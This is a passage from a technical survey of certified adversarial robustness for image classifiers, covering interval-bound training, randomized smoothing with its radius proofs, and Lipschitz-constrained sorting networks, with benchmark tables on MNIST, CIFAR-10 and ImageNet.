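|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Intervals inside, CROWN at the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's fixed slope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the highest certified accuracy on both datasets. The method in the third row uses the CROWN bound throughout training, whereas the full CROWN-IBP method shifts to intervals and can often beat IBP.

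Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one certifies at least as many inputs. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, because it keeps exact linear expressions except where a ReLU is undecided, yet it did worse. Tightness itself therefore cannot be the cause. Gradient descent must be failing to find the good networks, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons.

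Some of the tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Consider the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable constant w. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give this value exactly. When a ReLU's input t can be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by the line 0 if the range of t extends further below zero, and by the line t if it extends further above. For w ≤ 0 it uses 0 and also gets 1. Just above w = 0 it uses t, and the bound drops from 1 to w, which is close to zero. The gradient on one side of the jump carries no information about the other side. hBox has similar jumps at the points where a ReLU becomes certainly on.

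The fixed-slope bound has no jumps, but it depends on the weights in a very complicated way, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds at the output change piecewise linearly. The fixed-slope bound instead uses the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such fractions. By their formula, a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons can have an output bound that is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima.

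The comparison between hBox and intervals is the clearest evidence for the first reason, since neither is sensitive in this sense and only hBox has jumps. To vary the jumps directly, Jovanović and colleagues loosened the intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed. At one setting, the constant version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. A tighter version with few jumps certified 78.3%, but the one with the most jumps certified only 11.3%, about the share of test images that show the digit 1. Tighter bounds therefore help until the jumps ruin the optimization. None of the repaired relaxations they tried beat plain intervals, because removing the jumps or the sensitivity usually made the bound looser or introduced another defect.

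### What interval training does to the weights

An easy loss would help little if the interval bounds stayed loose. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain how training tightens them, starting with networks that have no activations. Two linear layers W₁ and W₂ amount to the single matrix W₂W₁, so the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε. Intervals give |W₂||W₁|ε, which allows no cancellation. If the hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the output adds them, the output is 2x₁, which has an exact radius of 2ε but an interval radius of 4ε. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius, here ½, the tightness of the network.

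Each path from an input to an output through a hidden neuron contributes the product of two weights. The ratio is 1 for every input box only if, for each input and output, all these products have the same sign. Nonnegative weights, as in some monotone networks, satisfy this condition, but in general it severely restricts what the network can compute. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the combined matrix has 100 entries, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

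At random initialization, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Interval training (IBP) raises it, to nearly 1 in experiments on ReLU networks. Adversarial training and training on other relaxations barely changed it. An IBP-trained network becomes tight by learning to avoid cancellations between neurons, which makes it easy to certify but less accurate. Making the networks wider improved certified accuracy, but making them deeper did not. Mao and colleagues also found that robustness does not generally require high tightness, so plain interval training imposes more tightness than a good verifier needs.

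### What the bounds can prove in principle

Networks that avoid this loss of accuracy exist in principle. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded domain, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired and has interval bounds on every box that are as close as desired to the function's exact range there. Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the result to other activations but showed that no efficient general procedure can construct such networks.

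In the other direction, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot verify. This is compatible with the theorem of Baader and colleagues, who fix the function and the tolerance before finding a network, because Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then find a requirement that interval analysis cannot verify for it. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. Given any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, 2 apart, that no such network can classify with interval certificates at that radius, even though the balls around the points do not overlap. Depth is therefore necessary for some tasks, although it makes intervals looser at the start of training.

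The convex relaxation barrier described by Salman and colleagues limits every linear-relaxation verifier that replaces each ReLU with its triangle, whatever slopes it uses. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function only of the weighted sum that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier, while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by considering each activation in that sum separately. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle's upper side is 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 it allows an output of 1, although the true value is 0. The smallest convex set containing the function's graph over the square of inputs allows only 0 at that point. A fast verifier built on this idea outperformed the best that any triangle-based method could achieve. Branch-and-bound can also get past the barrier, and as it became more powerful, it changed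 what training had to accomplish.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

If a strong verifier will examine the network afterwards, the training loss no longer has to be a valid bound. The attack loss underestimates the worst case and the interval loss overestimates it, often greatly. Most of the leading methods since 2023 aim between them:

- SABR runs an attack to find a damaging input, places a small box around it inside the ball, and computes the interval loss on that box alone. The radius of the box is a fixed fraction of ε.
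- TAPS splits the network in two. Intervals carry the full ball through the first part, and an attack then searches the resulting box of activations for the point that does most harm in the second part. The overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same starting from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the correct class's leads under attack with the interval lower bounds on those leads, and then computes a single loss from the averages.

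*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), by De Palma and colleagues, attributes the success of such losses to their expressivity. A loss is expressive if raising one parameter from 0 to 1 moves it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss without ever decreasing it. Suppose there is one rival class, and the correct class leads by 2 under attack, but intervals guarantee only a lead of −4. The attack loss is then about 0.13 and the interval loss about 4.02. With equal weights, MTL-IBP averages the two losses to get 2.07, while CC-IBP averages the leads to get −1, which gives a loss of 1.31.

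The best weight for the interval loss depends strongly on the radius. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, MTL-IBP used a weight of only 0.004 at 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, a small weight tightens the intervals enough for branch-and-bound to complete the verification.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes AD-CERT, which, like De Palma's method, trains a student network using an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT replaces the attack loss with one that trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, rather than to match the teacher's internal features. It then adds the interval loss with a chosen weight. In a common setup, this improved certified accuracy over feature matching by up to 5.4 points.

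### Results on CIFAR-10

Published comparisons were unreliable for a long time because each paper used its own schedule, tuning and verifier. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods in one code base with the same seven-layer convolutional network and certified the results with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then tuned four of the methods with an automatic search over the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They certified with αβ-CROWN, another branch-and-bound verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. For the 2026 study, the table shows the networks that Kaulen et al. chose to compare with CTBENCH.

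| Method | 2/255, MN-BaB | 2/255, αβ-CROWN | 8/255, MN-BaB | 8/255, αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | – | 49.96 / 35.25 | – |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | – | 51.49 / 35.11 | – |
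| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, the best of the mixed losses, MTL-IBP, gains more than eight points of certified accuracy and more than ten points of clean accuracy over plain IBP. TAPS gains only about five points of certified accuracy and seven of clean accuracy. Much of the advantage over CROWN-IBP arose because that method had been poorly tuned, and the automatic search raised its clean accuracy by nearly nine points. The tuned CROWN-IBP keeps a substantial share of the linear bound at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255.

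At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved. Plain IBP certifies as many images as any newer method in the table, and the newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy. De Palma's distilled network, certified with the OVAL branch-and-bound verifier, reaches 35.05%. A better verifier would not help much, because the MTL-IBP network's accuracy under attack in CTBENCH was 36.02%, 0.61 points above its certified accuracy.

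At 2/255, by contrast, the ranking depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the settings from the original papers and certified them with CROWN alone, which takes little time. Plain IBP scored 53.21%, MTL-IBP 50.09% and SABR 46.29%. With branch-and-bound, the original papers had reported 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. De Palma estimated that this search would take about 30 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 test set for a distilled network that took four and a half hours to train. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change how the methods compared on CIFAR-10, and they argue that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

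Most of these figures also somewhat overstate performance, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, tuning on a held-out fifth of the training data instead. At 2/255, every method's trade-off curve became strictly worse.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 can exceed the plateau near 35%. SortNet, a network of distance neurons, reaches 40.39% at that radius in De Palma's survey of published results, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%.

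## Smoothing any classifier with noise: Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019

Interval bounds and convex relaxations propagate the perturbation ball through a network layer by layer, so they work well only on networks trained for them. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label, so it needs no access to the layers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible ℓ2 radius for this vote and certified a classifier on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no deterministic method could do at the time.

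### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Gaussian noise of level σ adds to each coordinate of the input an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x plus noise. Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Then g gives the same answer at every input within an ℓ2 distance of

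R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.06, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55), or about 0.71. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which need not be a neural network. It also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof considers an adversary who chooses both the base classifier and the perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two overlapping clouds. The adversary must assign the top class to a region that holds a share pA of the first cloud, but wants this region to hold as little as possible of the second. The best choice is the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far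 a point lies along δ. The adversary's best region is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

What remains is one-dimensional. Since the half-space holds a share pA of the first cloud, its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x in the direction of δ. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the top class keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

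By the same argument, the probability of any other class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The lower bound on the top class's probability is larger than this upper bound exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R.

The two half-spaces also show that the bound is tight. A base classifier built from them has exactly the probabilities pA and pB at x, and its vote changes just beyond R. Because δ can point in any direction, the two probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger region.

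For a particular network, however, R may be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns class B on an interval around 0 and class A everywhere else. Noise around 0 lands in the interval slightly less than half the time, so class A wins narrowly there and R is tiny. But noise around any other point lands in the interval even less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction at 0. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, smoothing changes no predictions and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

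Two earlier proofs gave smaller radii. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, who used smoothing to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, based their proof on differential privacy, a theory developed to protect individuals' data in published statistics. A noisy computation is private if a small change to its input can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor plus a small constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how to turn this inequality into a robustness certificate. Bai Li and colleagues improved the radius in a 2019 paper. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) reports that Li's team used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues' radius is much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's.

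### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

A second proof, by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, connects smoothing to the margin rule. It bounds how fast the probability p of a class can change as the input moves. The steepest case is again a half-space, where the slope is the height of the standard bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. This is 0.40/σ when p is 0.5, but only 0.027/σ when p is 0.99. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by just enough to cancel this difference, so the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the base network is.

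The margin between the top two transformed scores is Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Each score changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. Setting this bound equal to the margin and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R again.

Without the transformation, the certificate would be much weaker. Suppose there are two classes and pA is 0.99. The slope limit of 0.40/σ alone guarantees only that pA stays above 0.5 within 1.23σ of x, while the transformed score guarantees it within 2.33σ. As pA approaches 1, the distance guaranteed by the transformed score grows without limit, but the distance from the slope limit alone never exceeds 1.25σ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the result for a class with probability p at x. At distance r from x, the probability of that class lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

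### Certifying by counting votes

No one can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as a guess at the top class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound on pA that has at most a chance α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
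4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The last step sets pB, the runner-up's probability, to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which reduces the formula for R to σΦ⁻¹(pA). This usually makes R only slightly smaller, because most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single class.

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies receive the same label. The chance of this is pA raised to the power 100,000. The lower bound is the value of pA that makes this chance equal to 0.001, about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the certified radius is about 1.9. No input can receive a larger radius at these settings, even if the base classifier gives every input the same label, which makes the true radius infinite. If 1,000 of the 100,000 votes go to other classes, the lower bound falls to 0.989 and the radius to about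 1.15.

Extra samples raise this ceiling slowly. It is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million.

### Results by noise level

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one usually labels noisy images badly. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius the vote can certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of noise, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The first table shows certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet test images, where the value at radius 0 is the clean accuracy.

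| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
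| σ = 1 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the ceiling on the radius. More noise raises the ceiling but hides more of the image, so each σ suits a different range of radii. (The summary table at the start of the paper attributes the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5. That is impossible, since the ceiling there is 1.9, and the detailed results show that it belongs to σ = 1.)

Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the convex relaxation. They trained the small CIFAR-10 ResNet architecture of Wong and colleagues on noisy images and smoothed it. The smoothed network certified more images than the original, which was trained with the robust loss, at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the filters that the robust loss leaves unused.

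### Attacking the average during training

Salman and colleagues kept the certificate and improved the base classifier with adversarial training. Attacking the smoothed classifier helped more than attacking the base classifier. Their attack averaged the correct class's probability over noisy copies of the input, then raised the loss of that average. An attack that raised the average loss instead would concentrate on copies the base classifier already misclassifies. For example, suppose the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.01 nearly doubles the average loss but reduces the average probability only from 0.5 to 0.455.

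For each training image, they searched for such an attack in a few gradient steps, using one to eight noisy copies. They then trained the network on the attacked image with the same noise added. The certificate doesn't depend on the quality of the attack, because the final model goes through the same sampling procedure as before. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. Pretraining on small ImageNet pictures and adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised the CIFAR-10 result at a radius of 0.25 from 73% to 81%, but the extra data added at most two points at radii of 1 or more.

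### Denoising with a pretrained model

Training a large network on noisy images takes a lot of computation. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which avoids this by putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing Gaussian noise, which is the task here, and a single denoising step is enough. For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million.

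In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) freeze a pretrained vision transformer and train a small number of added weights on noisy images instead of using a denoiser. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy comparable to diffusion denoising while training about a thousandth as many parameters.

All these methods use one noise level σ for every input, although the best level varies greatly from image to image. Letting σ depend on the input is risky for the same reason that cascades fail. A small perturbation could change σ, and the certificate computed for the old σ would no longer apply. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the ball. To guarantee this, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure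 probabilities are added. They also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The table below compares certified accuracies. The first three rows use the best noise level for each radius, and Salman and colleagues also chose the best training settings for each radius. The last row uses a single model per dataset. Sun and colleagues measured the diffusion denoising figures using pretrained models.

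| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 43% | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Salman and colleagues, no extra data | 56% | 43% | 37% | 28% | 58% | 48% | 33% | 18% |
| Diffusion denoising | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% | 57.0% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 4.9% |
| Sun and colleagues, adaptive noise | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

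Diffusion denoising clearly improves results on ImageNet up to a radius of 1. At larger radii, and at most radii on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks of 2019 still do better, although part of the gap may come from sampling, because the first two rows use 100,000 noisy copies per image and the last two only 10,000. Adaptive noise beats an earlier adaptive method at most radii, by 17.1% in relative terms at radius 1 on ImageNet. But at every ImageNet radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels certifies more images. The adaptive model has the advantage that nobody has to choose a radius in advance. With σ fixed at 0.5, diffusion denoising certifies nothing at radius 2, and with σ fixed at 1, its clean accuracy is 56.0%, compared with 74.0% for the adaptive model.

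### The price of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Sun and colleagues, using diffusion denoising and 10,000 samples, took about 14 seconds per image on a newer graphics card, or 23 seconds with adaptive noise. Deterministic Lipschitz networks, which now also work on ImageNet, certify an input in one forward pass.

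Prediction without a certificate takes much less time. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier answered in 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of the images. It abstained on 12%, most of which it would have labeled wrongly. But an attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, where the classifier often abstains.

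*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes replacing most of the sampling with a formula. It approximates the network near each input by a linear function and calculates how the noise passes through that function. The paper reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a linear approximation can differ from the network, whereas ordinary smoothing takes its votes from the real network.

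The small chance of a false certificate is easier to reduce. At α = 0.001, up to about ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 images could be false on average. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. With 100,000 samples, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the samples would restore it. This weakens Hu and colleagues' other argument, that a lower rate would require many more samples. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on α. But the guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can violate it.

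### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

An ℓ∞ ball of radius r in d dimensions fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R also guarantees R/√d in ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues' best model at that radius, chosen from all their models including those with extra training data, certified 68.2% of the test images, compared with 64.5% for the best deterministic ReLU network described earlier. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and their models certify at most 25% of the images at 1.75, compared with about 35% for plain interval training at 8/255.

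For ImageNet, √d is 388, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 pixels by turning each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the classifier could tolerate four times the σ and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius would stay the same, because √d also grows by a factor of four. But averaging destroys detail in real photographs, and the clean accuracy of their ImageNet classifier was already down to 44% at σ = 1.

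Nor does noise with a different shape solve the problem. Lee and colleagues worked out the case of uniform noise between −γ and γ, where the noisy copies of an input fill a box. If every coordinate of the input moves by r, the old and new boxes share a fraction (1 − r/(2γ))ᵈ of their volume. In the worst case the top class loses all its votes outside the shared part, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is

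2γ − 2γ(1.5 − pA)^(1/d).

With γ = 1 and pA = 0.99, this is about 0.11/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002/255 for ImageNet. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, even faster than the Gaussian radius. In 2020, three groups, led by Avrim Blum, Greg Yang and Aounon Kumar, showed that the difficulty extends to broad classes of noise. When a certificate uses only the class probabilities, the noise in each pixel must grow roughly with √d to keep the same ℓ∞ radius.

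Changing the noise does help in some other norms. In ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, the same uniform noise certifies a radius of γ(2pA − 1), whatever the dimension. In a comparison in the Laplace-bridged paper, uniform noise certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, while the better of two methods with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, certified 38.8%. Lee and colleagues also developed certificates against changes of any size to a limited number of pixels, using noise that replaces randomly chosen pixels with random values.

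## Orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations: Anil et al. and Li et al., 2019

If a network has a small, known Lipschitz constant, the margin rule certifies an input without the sampling that smoothing needs. Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm is enough to keep the constant at or below 1, but the resulting network may no longer be able to produce large margins.

### Early ways to control the constant

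Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed each weight matrix W toward orthogonality by penalizing the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. After every ordinary training step, they took one small gradient step on this penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The update changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it toward 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 0.5 rises by only about 0.0001 per step. The singular values of a trained network ended up close to 1, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Cisse and colleagues computed no certificates and instead measured accuracy under a one-step gradient attack. When the perturbation's norm was about 1/45 of the image's, their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.10%, compared with 67.21% for an ordinary network.

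Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) leaves the weights unconstrained and changes the loss instead. Before computing the cross-entropy, it adds √2 · cL to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired certified radius and L is the current upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The loss is then small only if the correct class leads by more than the margin rule requires at radius c. Training can achieve this by widening the margin or lowering L. The certificates are valid, but they depend on a layer-by-layer bound, and the loss only discourages that bound from growing.

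Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalization in 2018 to stabilize the training of image generators. It divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which takes little computation. The largest singular value becomes 1, but the others shrink in the same proportion, so singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.25 and 0.125.

Further training may not repair this. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) show this with a small example in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. Suppose a matrix has two singular values, a and b, neither of which may exceed 1, and training should maximize 2a + b. The best choice is a = b = 1. But each gradient step raises a twice as much as b, and dividing both by a then pulls b back down. Training settles at a = 1 and b = 0.5.

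### Gradient attenuation

During backpropagation, a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot lengthen the gradient, and every singular value below 1 can shorten it. If each of 20 layers keeps 90% of the gradient's length, only 12% remains at the input. The network's output then changes far more slowly with its input than a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow.

The margin rule divides by the Lipschitz bound, not by the true slope, so scores that change more slowly than the bound allows weaken the certificate. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case for two classes. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is a function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. If the difference between the two scores equals this distance, the certificate is exact. If the difference grows more slowly, the certified radius is smaller than the true one.

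ReLU makes this ideal impossible. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each entry separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function.

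The proof starts at the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so if its final length is 1, no layer can have shortened it either. The last layer's weights wᵢ must therefore have squares that sum to 1, and the sum must still be 1 after each weight is multiplied by the slope σᵢ of the activation that feeds it. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

Σ (1 − σᵢ²) wᵢ² = 0.

No term can be negative, so every activation with a nonzero weight has slope 1 almost everywhere. These activations are linear, so the last two layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to one linear layer.

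A ReLU network under this constraint therefore cannot compute |x|. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, but dividing each layer by its spectral norm, √2, gives |x|/2.

Anil and colleagues observed the same conflict in trained networks. When they limited MNIST networks to a Lipschitz constant of 10, the steepest slopes of the ReLU network reached only about 8. Under the tightest limits they tried, about 10% of the ReLUs were active for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

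### Sorting instead of clipping

Their remedy combines orthogonal weight matrices with an activation called GroupSort, which sorts a layer's values within groups. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum. Artem Chernodub and Dimitri Nowicki had proposed this version in 2016 under another name. Sorting only permutes the values, so it preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation. It is still nonlinear because the permutation depends on the input.

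A MaxMin network can compute |x| exactly. An orthonormal first layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer multiplies the two entries by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds the results, which gives |x|. Both linear layers have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is exact here.

Anil and colleagues proved that if the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. If a matrix is not square, either its rows or its columns are then orthonormal. A layer that narrows the network preserves the length of every gradient, and a layer that widens it preserves the length of every input.

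To keep the matrices orthogonal, Anil and colleagues used an iteration that Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published in 1971. Its simplest form replaces a matrix A with

(3/2)A − (1/2)AAᵀA.

This is the Parseval update with β = ½, and it changes each singular value s to (3s − s³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The iteration converges if every singular value starts above 0 and no higher than 1, and any full-rank matrix can be rescaled to meet this condition.

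Cisse and colleagues correct the weights after each training step, whereas Anil and colleagues apply the iteration inside the network. They train an unconstrained matrix, the network uses its orthogonalized version, and gradients flow back through the iteration. Two or three rounds are enough for most of training, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the constraint tightly. The finished network stores the orthogonal matrices, so the iteration adds no computation at test time.

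Networks that sort activations in larger groups can represent some functions more compactly but are often harder to train. In a three-layer MNIST classifier with Björck orthogonalization, the test error was 1.25% with MaxMin, 1.54% with ReLU and 2.06% when each layer sorted all its values together.

### What sorting networks can approximate

Ordinary universal approximation theorems don't cover Lipschitz-bounded networks, because their constructions use large weights. Anil and colleagues proved a version for 1-Lipschitz functions. If a real-valued function on a closed, bounded set is 1-Lipschitz in some ℓp norm, then for any tolerance, some MaxMin network that is also 1-Lipschitz in that norm stays within that tolerance of it everywhere on the set.

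The proof uses lattices. A set of functions is a lattice if it contains the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Suppose that a lattice of 1-Lipschitz functions can also match any two values at any two points, provided that the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. Such a lattice can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function g, for the following reason:

1. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a member of the lattice that equals g at both x and y. Near y, it lies below g + ε.
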